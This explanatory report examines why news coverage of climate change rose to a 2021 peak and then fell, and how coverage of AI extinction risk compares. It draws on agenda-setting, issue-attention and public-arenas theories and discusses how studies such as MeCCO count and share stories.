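# News Attention to Climate Catastrophe and AI Extinction Risk: How It Shifts and Why

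## How researchers explain what the news pays attention to

News organisations publish a limited number of stories each day, and their subjects change from year to year, often while the underlying problems stay the same or get worse. Worldwide coverage of climate change, for example, peaked in 2021 and has fallen since. Meanwhile, the idea that artificial intelligence could kill everyone, once a topic for specialists, reached major news outlets in 2023 and became headline news in September 2026.

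Media attention here means the amount of news coverage a subject receives, measured as a count of stories or as a share of all stories. For more than fifty years, scholars of journalism and public opinion have tried to explain why it rises and falls. Their main theories are older than the fear of AI and most climate reporting, so researchers can test the theories' predictions against later coverage of both dangers.

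### The two dangers

Climate catastrophe means severe, large-scale harm from global warming, such as deadly heat, failed harvests and flooded coasts. Most climate scientists distinguish it from human extinction. AI extinction risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Only a small part of AI news covers this risk. Most is about products, companies, jobs and everyday use.

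Climate change and AI extinction risk give reporters very different material. Global warming is already doing measurable damage, so a journalist can visit a flooded town, cite a temperature record and ask a scientist how much warming contributed to the flood. Climate scientists agree that the planet is warming and that humans are the cause, and they argue mostly about how fast it will warm and how bad the effects will be. AI extinction is a forecast, and experts disagree about whether it could happen at all, how likely it is and when it might happen. Journalists covering it have to rely on what people say about it, or on smaller incidents with AI systems that may or may not be early signs.

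### Agenda-setting

News coverage matters partly because it influences which issues the public and politicians consider important. Researchers call this influence agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly settled on a candidate, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, they sorted the political content of the nine outlets that supplied almost all of the town's campaign news: five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks. They then compared how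 much the outlets and the voters emphasized each of the main issues. The correlation was +0.967 for prominent stories and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The study's tables list only five main issues, and a near-perfect correlation is much easier to get with five points than with fifty. The study also compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that any particular reader picked up a priority from any particular newspaper. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, though they thought rival explanations less plausible. One rival explanation was that voters and journalists were reacting to the same events, but McCombs and Shaw answered that voters had hardly any way to follow national politics except through the media. Another was that the outlets were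 catering to local interests, but none of the nine was based in Chapel Hill. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate were absorbing only their own side's news. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own party.

A decade later, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) still described the evidence as mixed and the direction of causation as disputed.

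If the news influences voters because they have no other way to follow politics, as in the reply above, then coverage should affect public concern about AI extinction more than concern about the climate. People can feel a heatwave and read an insurance bill without help from a newspaper. Many people also use AI every day, but daily use gives them little evidence about whether AI could end humanity.

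### News values

Agenda-setting theory doesn't explain how news outlets choose what to cover. McCombs and Shaw noticed that the nine outlets largely agreed on which campaign stories were major, although a newspaper used only about 15 percent of the material available to it on a given day. They attributed the agreement to a shared professional sense of what counts as major news, which the wire services reinforced.

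Researchers use the term "news values" for the qualities that lead journalists to judge something worth reporting. Published lists of these values differ in length, but most include recency, surprise, scale, harm, conflict, closeness to the audience, powerful or famous people, a human story, and a link to something already in the news.

Climate change scores well on scale and harm but badly on surprise, since this year's average temperature resembles last year's. It is recent news only when there is a storm, fire or summit. AI extinction has the largest possible scale and involves conflict between well-known scientists and very rich companies, but it lacks victims and pictures.

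### The issue-attention cycle

News values explain why an editor picks one story over another today. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was interested in what happens over years. He argued that American public interest in most domestic problems follows a regular course that has little to do with changes in the problems themselves. The course has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has barely noticed.
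2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic series of events (Downs's example is the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967) makes the public suddenly aware of the problem and confident that society can fix it quickly.
3. Then people realise the cost of progress. A solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, and many people turn out to benefit from the arrangements that cause the trouble. Car exhaust makes smog, but drivers like their cars.
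4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some suppress thoughts that they find threatening, and some get bored. Another issue has usually entered the second stage by then and has the advantage of novelty.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue lives on in what Downs calls a "twilight realm", with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that people created during the excitement mostly survive, and the issue receives more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

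Researchers still use Downs's scheme, and they apply it well beyond the domestic politics he had in mind. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of media coverage of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, cites earlier work on disease reporting in which coverage jumps when an outbreak starts, then focuses more on severity as the consequences mount.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that those generally have three features to some degree. First, a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is.

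Climate change fits Downs's idea fairly well. In any given year, floods and fires ruin the lives of a minority, though that minority may be growing. Fossil fuels benefit nearly everyone who drives, flies or heats a home. Disasters are exciting to watch, but the slow warming between them is not. Downs treated the environment as both an example and a possible test of his idea.

AI extinction risk fits Downs's conditions awkwardly. Nobody suffers from it yet, so there is no suffering minority, and extinction would leave no majority unharmed. The condition about benefits does hold, since companies, investors and ordinary users all gain from the technology that might be dangerous. The end of humanity is an exciting subject, but Downs's last condition also covers problems that lose their excitement, and a warning that people hear every month without any catastrophe following might lose it quite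 fast.

Neither danger fits Downs's assumption that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than by the time it does. That may be true of poverty or malnutrition. But warming accumulates, and whatever danger AI poses presumably grows with the power of the systems, so both problems can be larger when the public loses interest than when it first took notice.

### The public arenas model

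Downs followed one issue at a time and mentioned its rivals only briefly. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk focused on competition between issues in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in a set of "public arenas". The news media are one such arena, and Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* lists others, including legislatures, courts, films, campaign groups, foundations and the research community.

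Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has only so many columns, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has only so much money to give away. The public has limits too, including a limited stock of what Hilgartner and Bosk called "surplus compassion" for troubles beyond people's immediate concerns. So when one problem gains attention, at least one other has to lose it, and a problem can disappear from the news without having improved.

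Problems get more attention when they are dramatic. Novelty helps too, because audiences tire of a message they have heard too often. A problem also does better if it suits powerful political and economic interests, touches on wider cultural concerns, and fits the working habits of the arena, such as a newsroom's deadlines. Maratea adds, from later research, that claims do best when they can "piggyback" on dramatic real events. A problem that gains attention in one arena tends to spread to others.

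Hilgartner and Bosk called the people who draw attention to a problem operatives. They include activists, professionals, officials, interest groups and others with a stake in the problem's standing. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarise the resulting hierarchy. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number hold some attention because communities of operatives keep promoting them, and most stay on the margins.

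The original model is entirely verbal. Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned a simplified version of it into equations, in which every subject holds a share of total attention and the shares change step by step:

next share = current share + α × (current share − previous share) + noise

The number α measures how strongly platforms and their users favour whatever is already rising. If α is 0.5 and a subject has just climbed from 1 to 2 percent of attention, it gains another half a percentage point at the next step, before noise. The noise covers drama, culture, politics and organisational habits, which the model does not represent separately. If a subject's share falls below zero, a new subject replaces it. Finally, the model rescales all the shares to add up to one, which represents the carrying capacity. A rising subject keeps gaining until this limit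 slows it, and once its share starts to fall, each drop leads to a further drop.

Castaldo and colleagues call this a toy model and leave out external shocks such as wars and earthquakes, so we shouldn't expect it to reproduce a real year of news. Because total attention in the model is fixed, any gain for AI must come from other topics, such as an election, a war or celebrity gossip. The model gives no reason to expect that climate in particular will lose attention.

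News attention is still limited online, according to Maratea's work on blogs. Maratea accepted that the internet may have unlimited capacity but pointed out that readers' time does not grow with it, and that most readers and journalists concentrate on a few well-known sites.

Some evidence supports this limit on attention. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) reviews research showing that discussion of climate change dropped on Twitter and in the news during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of the studies found that it later recovered towards its old level. Another found much stronger support for a finite pool of attention than for a finite pool of worry, so people may still fear a danger after they stop talking about it.

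### Framing

Everything so far concerns how much attention a subject gets, but two newspapers can publish the same number of stories about a danger and leave their readers with opposite ideas of it. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how agenda-setting researchers had, by the early 2000s, expanded from studying the prominence of issues to also studying the prominence of their particular attributes, which brought the field closer to the study of framing.

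This report uses the definition of framing in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in order to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what to do. A story may cover only some of these four points. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Stories that used it presented civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

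Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the safer programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 would die.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents, because most readers will not think of the missing alternative themselves. But Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own ideas. Their ideas about AI extinction may come from films as much as from newspapers.

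### What the theories predict

| Theory | Climate catastrophe (slow, measured) | AI extinction risk (speculative, disputed) |
|---|---|---|
| News values | Coverage bunches around disasters, records and summits, and sags in between | Coverage bunches around warnings from prominent people and incidents with AI systems |
| Issue-attention cycle | After the peak, a long decline to a level still above the old one, with revivals | A steep rise, then a decline once the price of restraining AI becomes plain or the warnings grow stale |
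| Public arenas model | Coverage falls when rival subjects surge, whatever the weather does, and can recover when they fade | Coverage grows for as long as operatives and events supply fresh drama |
| Agenda-setting | Public concern follows coverage loosely, because people have other evidence | Public concern follows coverage closely |
| Framing | The response depends on which harms, culprits and remedies the stories stress | The response depends on whether the stories present a real danger, a fantasy or a sales pitch |

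The issue-attention cycle and the public arenas model both allow for a fall in climate coverage, but for different reasons, so the timing of a fall can help tell them apart. Downs argues that the public tires of an issue, which means coverage should fall even in a year with no major competing story. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, coverage should fall mainly when another story takes its space, so the decline should coincide with the other story's rise.

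Downs's cycle is the harder of the two to refute because he let its stages vary in length, so almost any rise and fall in coverage will fit them after the fact. But a second climate peak well above the first would be hard to reconcile with the cycle, and so would a collapse in AI coverage before the public had considered what it would give up by slowing AI down.

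## How much coverage each danger gets, and how it is counted

To test these theories, researchers need to know when climate coverage fell and by how much, and they need the same figures for competing topics. Several groups publish such figures, but their estimates of climate change's share of the news range from about half a percent to somewhere below 3 percent, mostly because their methods differ. A further problem is that most figures on AI measure coverage of the whole technology rather than of extinction risk.

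### How to count stories

Nobody can read every article, so researchers search a digital archive. They make four decisions along the way:

1. They choose the outlets. National newspapers, local papers, news sites and broadcasters differ a lot in what they cover, so the result holds only for the kinds of outlet in the sample.
2. They choose the search terms, such as "climate change" or "global warming".
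3. They set a matching rule, which determines what a story must contain to count. The loosest rule accepts a single mention anywhere in the text. A stricter one might require the term in the headline, or have a person or a language model judge what the story is about.
4. They decide whether to divide by anything. Without a denominator, the result is a count, such as 300 stories in a month. With one, it is a share, usually of all the stories that the same outlets published in the same period.

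A newspaper might profile a senator and mention in the ninth paragraph that she cares about climate change, then report a flood on the next page without mentioning warming. Under the loosest rule, which counts every article containing "climate change", a search would include the profile and miss the flood. Requiring the term in the headline would exclude the profile but still miss the flood.

The choice of unit can also change how large the gap between outlets appears. The progressive watchdog group Media Matters found that in 2025 the American network CBS broadcast 85 segments on climate change and its rival NBC broadcast 82. The gap was wider in minutes, with 242 for CBS and 198 for NBC.

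### MeCCO's method

The best-known count of climate stories comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder, whose worldwide series starts in January 2004. For 2025, MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* lists 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries and 14 languages. Project leader Max Boykoff says in the SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) that the team looks for broad geographic spread, high circulation and reliable access to the material.

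*World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2004-2026* (Kjerulf Petersen, Lyytimäki and colleagues, 2026) draws on three commercial archives, LexisNexis, ProQuest and Factiva. Each month, the team counts the items that contain "climate change" or "global warming", or similar terms in another language, such as "cambio climático" or "calentamiento global" in Spanish and "Klimawandel" or "globale Erwärmung" in German. One mention is enough, so an opinion column that brings up global warming in passing counts as much as an investigation of an oil company. The team does not divide the counts by the outlets' total output.

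*United States Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (Boykoff, Bruns and colleagues, 2026) tracks five papers: the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and the *Los Angeles Times*. In November 2025, the month of a United Nations climate conference, these papers published 362 matching articles. That is about 12 a day, or two or three per paper.

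MeCCO's great advantage is that it has measured much the same thing for more than twenty years. Mike Schäfer, a communication researcher at the University of Zurich who does not work on the project, told the journalist Chris Mooney that he did not think a better dataset of the same breadth and length existed. Mooney's article for ReportEarth, *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025), also describes the method's weaknesses.

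One weakness is that the sample changes. The dataset MeCCO released in June 2026 covers 131 outlets in 59 countries. *World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2004-2026* (Aoyagi, Appelgren and colleagues, 2026), a later update that runs to July 2026, lists 127 outlets in 58 countries. When an outlet leaves, the world total drops even if the remaining outlets publish as many stories as before, unless the researchers remove the departed outlet's old stories from the series. Losing four of 131 outlets could not cause a large fall on its own, but it could affect month-to-month comparisons.

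The sample is also incomplete. In a comment on Mooney's article, Boykoff wrote that MeCCO does not cover Mandarin or Swahili, the Pacific island nations, social media, newsletters or non-profit sites such as Inside Climate News. Without Mandarin, it misses most of the news that people read in China, the largest emitter of greenhouse gases. Mooney observes that climate reporting has lately grown mostly at specialist, local and non-profit outlets, so MeCCO may show a decline when some of the work has only moved elsewhere.

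### Counts and shares

MeCCO's missing denominator is harder to deal with. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 stories in a month, 20 of them on climate change. A year later, after a round of layoffs, it publishes 700, and 15 are on climate change. The count has fallen by 25 percent, but the share has risen from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, because the rest of the paper shrank faster. In general:

new share = old share × (1 − fall in climate stories) ÷ (1 − fall in all stories)

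In the example, that is 2.0 × 0.75 ÷ 0.70, or about 2.1. Readers would conclude that the paper was losing interest in the climate if they saw only the count, but that its interest was holding up if they saw only the share.

Newspapers have been shrinking, but that probably doesn't explain all of the recent fall in climate coverage. *Windfall war profits* (2026), from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), reports that worldwide coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was 25 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. Schäfer told ReportEarth that MeCCO's figures do not reveal the effects of the economic crisis at established news outlets, which publish fewer articles overall, and Boykoff agreed that the team does not adjust for it. Still, climate change would have kept its share of coverage only if these outlets had published 25 percent fewer stories overall within a year.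 A single paper might cut that much, but it would be very surprising across more than a hundred outlets on several continents. The *Washington Post*, for example, laid off almost half its newsroom in February 2026, according to Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026).

Studies that measure climate coverage as a share of all stories also find a decline. The media-criticism group FAIR searched for the phrase "climate change" on 248 American national news sites in Media Cloud, an open database of online news. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that the phrase appeared in 2.4 percent of stories in 2021 and 1.3 percent in 2025. *Decreasing Climate Media Coverage in the United States and Germany*, from the University of Hamburg research blog Climate Matters, finds falling shares in both countries at nearly every outlet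 the blog follows. Shrinking newspapers therefore can't account for all of the drop in MeCCO's count, though they may account for part of it.

Shares can also mislead. If a news site with 20 climate stories in 1,000 hires a technology team that adds 100 stories about AI, climate's share falls from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, even though the site has cut nothing. On a chart, this looks the same as AI pushing climate out of the news. To show that a newsroom took space or staff away from climate, a researcher needs the count as well as the share, and preferably some knowledge of who was working on what.

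### What search terms miss

MeCCO's choice of search terms causes a different kind of error. James Painter, who studies climate coverage at Oxford's Reuters Institute, told ReportEarth that much recent British coverage is about "net zero", the country's contested 2050 target of emitting no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the atmosphere. Some of these articles never use the words "climate change" or "global warming", so MeCCO does not count them, even though they concern the central dispute in British climate policy. Painter still thought British coverage had fallen.

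Lucy McAllister, who works on the MeCCO data, raised a similar doubt about the United States. The Biden administration promoted clean energy, environmental justice and a "just transition" for workers in polluting industries, and McAllister wondered whether reporters had started using these terms instead of the older ones.

Another member of the team, Rogelio Fernández-Reyes of the University of Seville, reports that including "greenhouse gases", "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" in the search terms changed the 2000–2024 total for the Spanish newspapers in MeCCO's sample by 11.9 percent. He added that many reports on the subject use none of these phrases.

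A steady error of this size would distort a trend very little, because it would lower every year's count by the same proportion. But the trend becomes misleading if the error grows. If a pair of search terms catches 90 percent of climate stories in one year and 80 percent a few years later, the count falls by 11 percent even though coverage hasn't changed.

FAIR's data provide some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that journalists merely swapped one general term for another. The share of stories using "climate crisis" fell along with the share using "climate change", going from an average of 0.4 percent in 2021 to 0.1 percent in early 2026 for "climate crisis". Painter could still be right, since a story about net zero may contain neither phrase. A good test would be to count stories that mention "net zero", "heat pump" or "carbon tax" but lack the standard terms, and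 see whether their number has grown.

Searches can also miss articles because of grammar. MeCCO's Finnish term for climate change is "ilmastonmuutos", but "of climate change" is "ilmastonmuutoksen", and an exact search for the first would miss the second unless the researcher included other forms of the word. These errors affect comparisons between countries more than the trend within one country.

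Searches also pick up irrelevant articles. *Climate Change in American Media*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Davis, concludes that the field's standard method of classifying texts overestimates coverage. By its measure, American media give climate change less attention than earlier studies reported, and that attention has grown more slowly. A keyword count can be too low because it misses the net-zero articles and too high because it includes the senator's profile, and the two errors may not cancel out.

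### Why estimates of climate's share differ

The lowest prominent estimate comes from a preprint by Lee, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2026), *From Silence to Whisper*. They collected 6,482,999 articles that CNN, *USA Today*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published between 1984 and 2025. They used large language models to sort each article into one of 16 topics and flag any reference to climate change. Climate change accounted for 0.55 percent of the total (roughly 36,000 articles). The economy made up 22.41 percent, and sports and entertainment made up 19.82 percent, 36 times the share for climate change.

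Coverage varied widely around its four-decade average. It was very low until the mid-2000s and came close to 4 percent in its highest month. Lee and colleagues used an algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages, and found two upward shifts, in November 2006 and January 2021. After each one, coverage settled at a higher level. It has declined since 2023.

They link the first shift to Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and the second to the Biden administration's early climate plans. These are reasonable guesses, but the algorithm only supplies dates, and many other things happened in both periods. They also mention the Inflation Reduction Act, a large climate and energy law passed in August 2022. It may have helped keep coverage high, but it cannot have started a shift in January 2021.

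Nieman Reports cites the 0.55 percent figure and adds that it holds "with minor variations over the last 40 years". The preprint's results contradict this. The figure is an average, which can hide a large change. For example, a subject that took 0.2 percent of the news for thirty years and 1.6 percent for the next ten would average 0.55 percent over the forty years, even though its share had grown eightfold.

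Lee and colleagues also tested whether coverage rises after the opening of each annual UN climate conference (COP) and after major hurricanes reach the United States, by comparing climate change's share of the news before and after. Coverage jumped on the day a COP began and faded over the next 30 days, and the jump was bigger for recent conferences than for early ones. Hurricanes had no detectable effect. The team thinks this is because few hurricane stories mention how climate change makes the storms more dangerous. If so, the result partly reflects word choice, because a hurricane story that doesn't mention climate change isn't counted as climate coverage.

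This fits poorly with the idea that climate coverage gathers around disasters because they have news value. A disaster seems to increase climate coverage only when reporters connect it to climate change, and they may do so more readily for some disasters than for others. MeCCO recorded a 60 percent rise in climate coverage at the five American newspapers in January 2025, which it attributed to both the Los Angeles wildfires and Donald Trump's first decisions on climate policy. Because both happened in the same month, the count alone cannot show how much each contributed.

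According to a summary in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #25 2026* (2026), mentions of climate are concentrated in environmental reporting and rare in stories about health or social justice. People who mainly read those stories will therefore see climate mentioned even less often than average.

Estimates for recent years are higher. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets in Media Cloud and found climate change in around 2 percent of stories from January 2025 to June 2026. In an older post, Climate Matters' *Addressing Misconceptions About News Media Coverage of Climate Change*, the Hamburg group reported that the share had stayed well below 3 percent in the United States and well below 2 percent in Germany. The group searched the Factiva archive with three sets of keywords: neutral terms for climate change, more urgent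 terms such as "climate crisis", and terms as strong as "climate emergency". The neutral terms were by far the most common.

| Source | Outlets | Period | What counts | Climate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 5 American national outlets | 1984–2025 | A language model finds a reference to climate change | 0.55% |
| Truthdig (FAIR's search) | 248 American national news sites | 2021 and 2025 | The phrase "climate change" | 2.4%, then 1.3% |
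| Simon | More than 1,600 English-language outlets | January 2025 to June 2026 | A mention of climate change | About 2% |
| Climate Matters | 10 American and 9 German outlets | Several years, including 2007 to 2018 | Any of a broad set of climate keywords | Well below 3% (US), well below 2% (Germany) |

The first row differs from the others mostly because Lee and colleagues include two decades in which American newspapers hardly mentioned the subject. The gap between FAIR's 1.3 percent and Simon's 2 percent is harder to explain, since both used Media Cloud and their periods overlap. Simon's sample extends beyond American national sites, and British or Australian outlets may write about the climate more. He may also have searched for more terms than FAIR, which used a single phrase.

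No single estimate is definitive. The 0.55 percent figure is useful for comparing climate change with sport over several decades, but not for describing the news in 2026. For English-language outlets that year, 1 to 2 percent is a fair summary. By every estimate, climate change takes up a very small part of the news, even when coverage peaks.

### AI and climate side by side

Simon, a researcher in Oxford, compared news coverage of AI and climate change because everyone he knew seemed to be talking about AI and no longer about the climate. He first checked the data at the start of 2026 and repeated the search in June, during a heatwave. Over the 18 months, AI appeared in about 10 percent of stories, five times as many as climate change. About 0.05 percent of stories mentioned both.

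That overlap is smaller than chance would produce. If mentions of AI were spread evenly through the news, they would appear in 10 percent of climate stories too, and 0.2 percent of all stories would contain both. Simon found a quarter of that, with only about one climate story in 40 mentioning AI, despite a loud public argument about data centres' electricity use. Newsrooms appear to treat AI and the climate as separate subjects, perhaps because different reporters cover them.

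The five-to-one ratio compares unlike things, because "climate change" is the name of a problem, while "AI" is the name of a technology and an industry and appears in stories about share prices, phones, homework, film contracts and football scouting. It would be fairer to compare "climate change" with a phrase for the dangers of AI, or perhaps to compare "AI" with "energy" or "weather", either of which would appear in far more than 2 percent of stories.

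So the 10 percent is at most a loose upper limit on coverage of AI extinction risk, since nearly every story about AI killing everyone will mention AI. To match climate change's coverage in Simon's period, extinction would have had to come up in one in five AI stories. If it came up in one in a hundred, it would have appeared in 0.1 percent of the news, a twentieth of climate's share. Studies of how the news describes AI's risks find that extinction is a minor theme even in that coverage. Simon's data also end in June 2026, three months before AI extinction risk became headline news.

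Stories about AI extinction risk are hard to count by keyword. A search for "AI" and "extinction" also finds articles about software that tracks endangered species. Many publishers and illustrators who fear for their income call AI an "existential threat", and adding "superintelligence" brings in company announcements that promise it as a product. Searches for these terms would also miss a story that says only "it could kill us all". Climate researchers can search for two standard phrases that most reporters have used for decades, but AI extinction has no such phrase. A careful count therefore needs people or a language model to read the stories, and someone has to decide whether to include sceptical columns about the risk.

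### Counting the apocalypse

One way around the problem is to start with the language of catastrophe and then see what it describes. The political scientist Erik Bleich and the classicist Christopher Star, both at Middlebury College, did this with the word "apocalypse". They first described the results in The Conversation, and an edited version appeared later as *Apocalypse Now?* (Bleich and Star, 2025).

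Researchers gathered every article containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to the end of 2023. They then removed articles that centred on religion or entertainment. That left 9,380 articles that mentioned at least one of four fears: nuclear war, disease, climate change and AI.

Until the end of the Cold War, nuclear war was the danger the papers most often linked to the apocalypse. Climate change and disease both overtook it in the 1990s, at about the same level. Climate change took a clear lead in the 2000s and extended it in the 2010s. This pattern broke with COVID-19, as the papers made almost three times as many links between disease and the apocalypse in the first four years of the 2020s as in all of the 2010s, or about seven times as many per year.

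Almost none of the apocalypse articles touched on AI until 2015. In 2023, more of them touched on AI than on nuclear war for the first time, even though the possibility of a nuclear strike was in the news during the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Bleich and Star treat these counts as an indicator of public fear. They base this on research by Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who argue that the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it. McCombs and Shaw's theory of agenda-setting is roughly the reverse. If they were right about the direction, the same articles would cause public fear as much as reflect it.

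The apocalypse count measures coverage of AI extinction better than a search for "AI" does, but it isn't adjusted for the total number of articles published, and the three newspapers changed a good deal over the 44 years. The essay gives no yearly totals for each fear, so readers can't tell by how much AI passed nuclear war. Journalists also use "apocalypse" loosely, as in "jobs apocalypse" for unemployment, and a column that mocks the fear of killer machines counts the same as one that shares it. The study does show fairly well that AI entered the vocabulary of catastrophe after 2015 and passed nuclear war in 2023.

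## Why climate coverage rose until 2021 and then fell

News organisations gave climate change little coverage in the late 1980s and a record amount in 2021. Worldwide coverage then fell every year through 2025 and began to pick up only in the spring of 2026. Researchers and journalists blame hostile politicians, cautious reporters, editors who think readers are tired of the subject, a shortage of events to report, and the loss of specialist staff. There is evidence for each, but some came too late to have started the decline.

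### The rise

MeCCO's worldwide counts begin in 2004. For 1988 to 2003, there are only studies of English-language newspapers. MeCCO's *Special Issue 2025* quotes a summary of the whole record by Anthony Watts, a blogger who campaigns against mainstream climate science. He says coverage was low in the late 1980s and jumped when the UN's climate science panel published its reports in 1990, 1995 and 2001, and when governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. His dates are more reliable than his explanations. He attributes the 2009 peak entirely to "Climategate", the release of emails stolen from climate scientists, but the release came only weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, so annual totals can't show how much each event contributed.

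MeCCO ranks the years since 2004 by their amount of coverage. It also reports that 2025 was 14 percent below 2024 and 38 percent below 2021, and MeCCO's *Special Issue 2024* put 2024 at 16 percent below 2023. From these figures we can work out roughly where the ten highest years stood, if 2021 is set at 100:

| Rank | Year | Level (2021 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 100 |
| 2 | 2022 | Between 86 and 100 |
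| 3 | 2023 | 86 |
| 4 | 2019 | Between 72 and 86 |
| 5 | 2007 | Between 72 and 86 |
| 6 | 2009 | Between 72 and 86 |
| 7 | 2024 | 72 |
| 8 | 2020 | Between 62 and 72 |
| 9 | 2008 | Between 62 and 72 |
| 10 | 2025 | 62 |

The 2021 peak in coverage was between 16 and 39 percent higher than the 2007 peak. This fits poorly with Downs's issue-attention cycle, which allows for occasional revivals of interest but not for one that exceeds the original surge.

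The table partly supports Schäfer, the Zurich researcher, who told ReportEarth in 2025 that he would not overestimate the recent decline because coverage had dropped before and was still above its level before 2020. Coverage in 2025 was higher than in any year from 2010 to 2018, including 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. But it was lower than in 2019 and in all three years from 2007 to 2009.

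In the United States, the rise was much steeper at a few big newspapers than elsewhere. Brookings' *The growing divide in media coverage of climate change* searched about 168 million articles that some 9,000 American news sources published between 2011 and 2022. It compared five elite papers (the same five that MeCCO tracks) with all the other outlets, which are mainly state and local. The share of articles mentioning climate change rose by 144 percent at the other outlets and roughly quadrupled at the elite papers, rising by 299 percent. In 2011, the other outlets gave climate a larger share of their coverage than the elite papers did on about a quarter of days. By 2022, they did so on about 3 percent of days.

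For the two groups combined, the share rose from 0.68 to 1.60 percent, an increase of 135 percent. This is smaller than the increase in either group because the database added many local outlets over the period, so the elite papers, which cover climate more heavily, made up a shrinking share of the total. By 2022, they supplied only 0.6 percent of the articles. The researchers could not separate original reporting from reprinted wire stories. They argue that reprinting should have made local papers look more like national ones, so the real gap between them may be even wider.

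They suggest that the elite papers pulled ahead because they hired climate reporters. Of the five papers, the *New York Times* contributed the most to the increase. Mooney, who covered climate for the *Washington Post* during those years, also attributes much of the growth after 2015 to deliberate investment by newsroom leaders.

Campaigners gave these reporters more to write about. Grist, an environmental news site, dates the change of mood to around 2019, when schoolchildren inspired by Greta Thunberg went on strike and American progressives campaigned for a Green New Deal. That year, journalists also founded Covering Climate Now, which pushes newsrooms to cover climate more. Then the pandemic interrupted the rise. Climate's share of the news in the elite papers dropped 41 percent in half a year, but it began rising again within about a year.

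The pandemic may also have raised the 2021 peak. Governments postponed the Glasgow climate summit from 2020 to 2021, and Mooney suspects that journalists arrived with a lot of pent-up energy. He compares measuring a decline from 2021 to measuring a temperature trend from a year with a strong El Niño. Starting from 2019 avoids this problem. On the estimates in the table, coverage in 2025 was 14 to 28 percent lower than in 2019, which is a smaller fall than from 2021 but still considerable.

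### The fall

The decline began in rich Western countries. In North America and Europe, coverage fell after the 2021 Glasgow summit, while in Africa and Latin America it peaked a year later, around the summit in Egypt. In 2025, coverage fell in every region, but unevenly. MeCCO ranks each month's coverage against the same month in the previous 21 years. In Latin America, months in 2025 still ranked, on average, between fourth and fifth highest out of 22, compared with between eleventh and twelfth in Europe and about fifteenth in Oceania.

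The drop was steepest around the turn of 2026, and the gap has narrowed since. The figures below come from the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *We live in troubled times* (2026) for May, *It reads like satire* (2026) for June, *Uncharted territory* (2026) for July, and its August issue.

| Month of 2026 | That month, compared with 2025 | Year so far, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May | −28% | −35% |
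| June | −13% | −32% |
| July | −9% | −28% |
| August | −2% | −25% |

Part of this is a real recovery. Coverage rose 4 percent in April, 8 percent in May and 14 percent in June, when Britain and France were breaking temperature records. But after August, a rise over the previous year is easier to achieve because coverage was so low in late 2025. MeCCO's *A crucial turning point* (2025) reported that coverage in October 2025 was 23 percent lower than in October 2024, and December 2025 ranked seventeenth out of 22 Decembers. Coverage in the autumn of 2026 could match the previous year's and still be far below its level in 2021.

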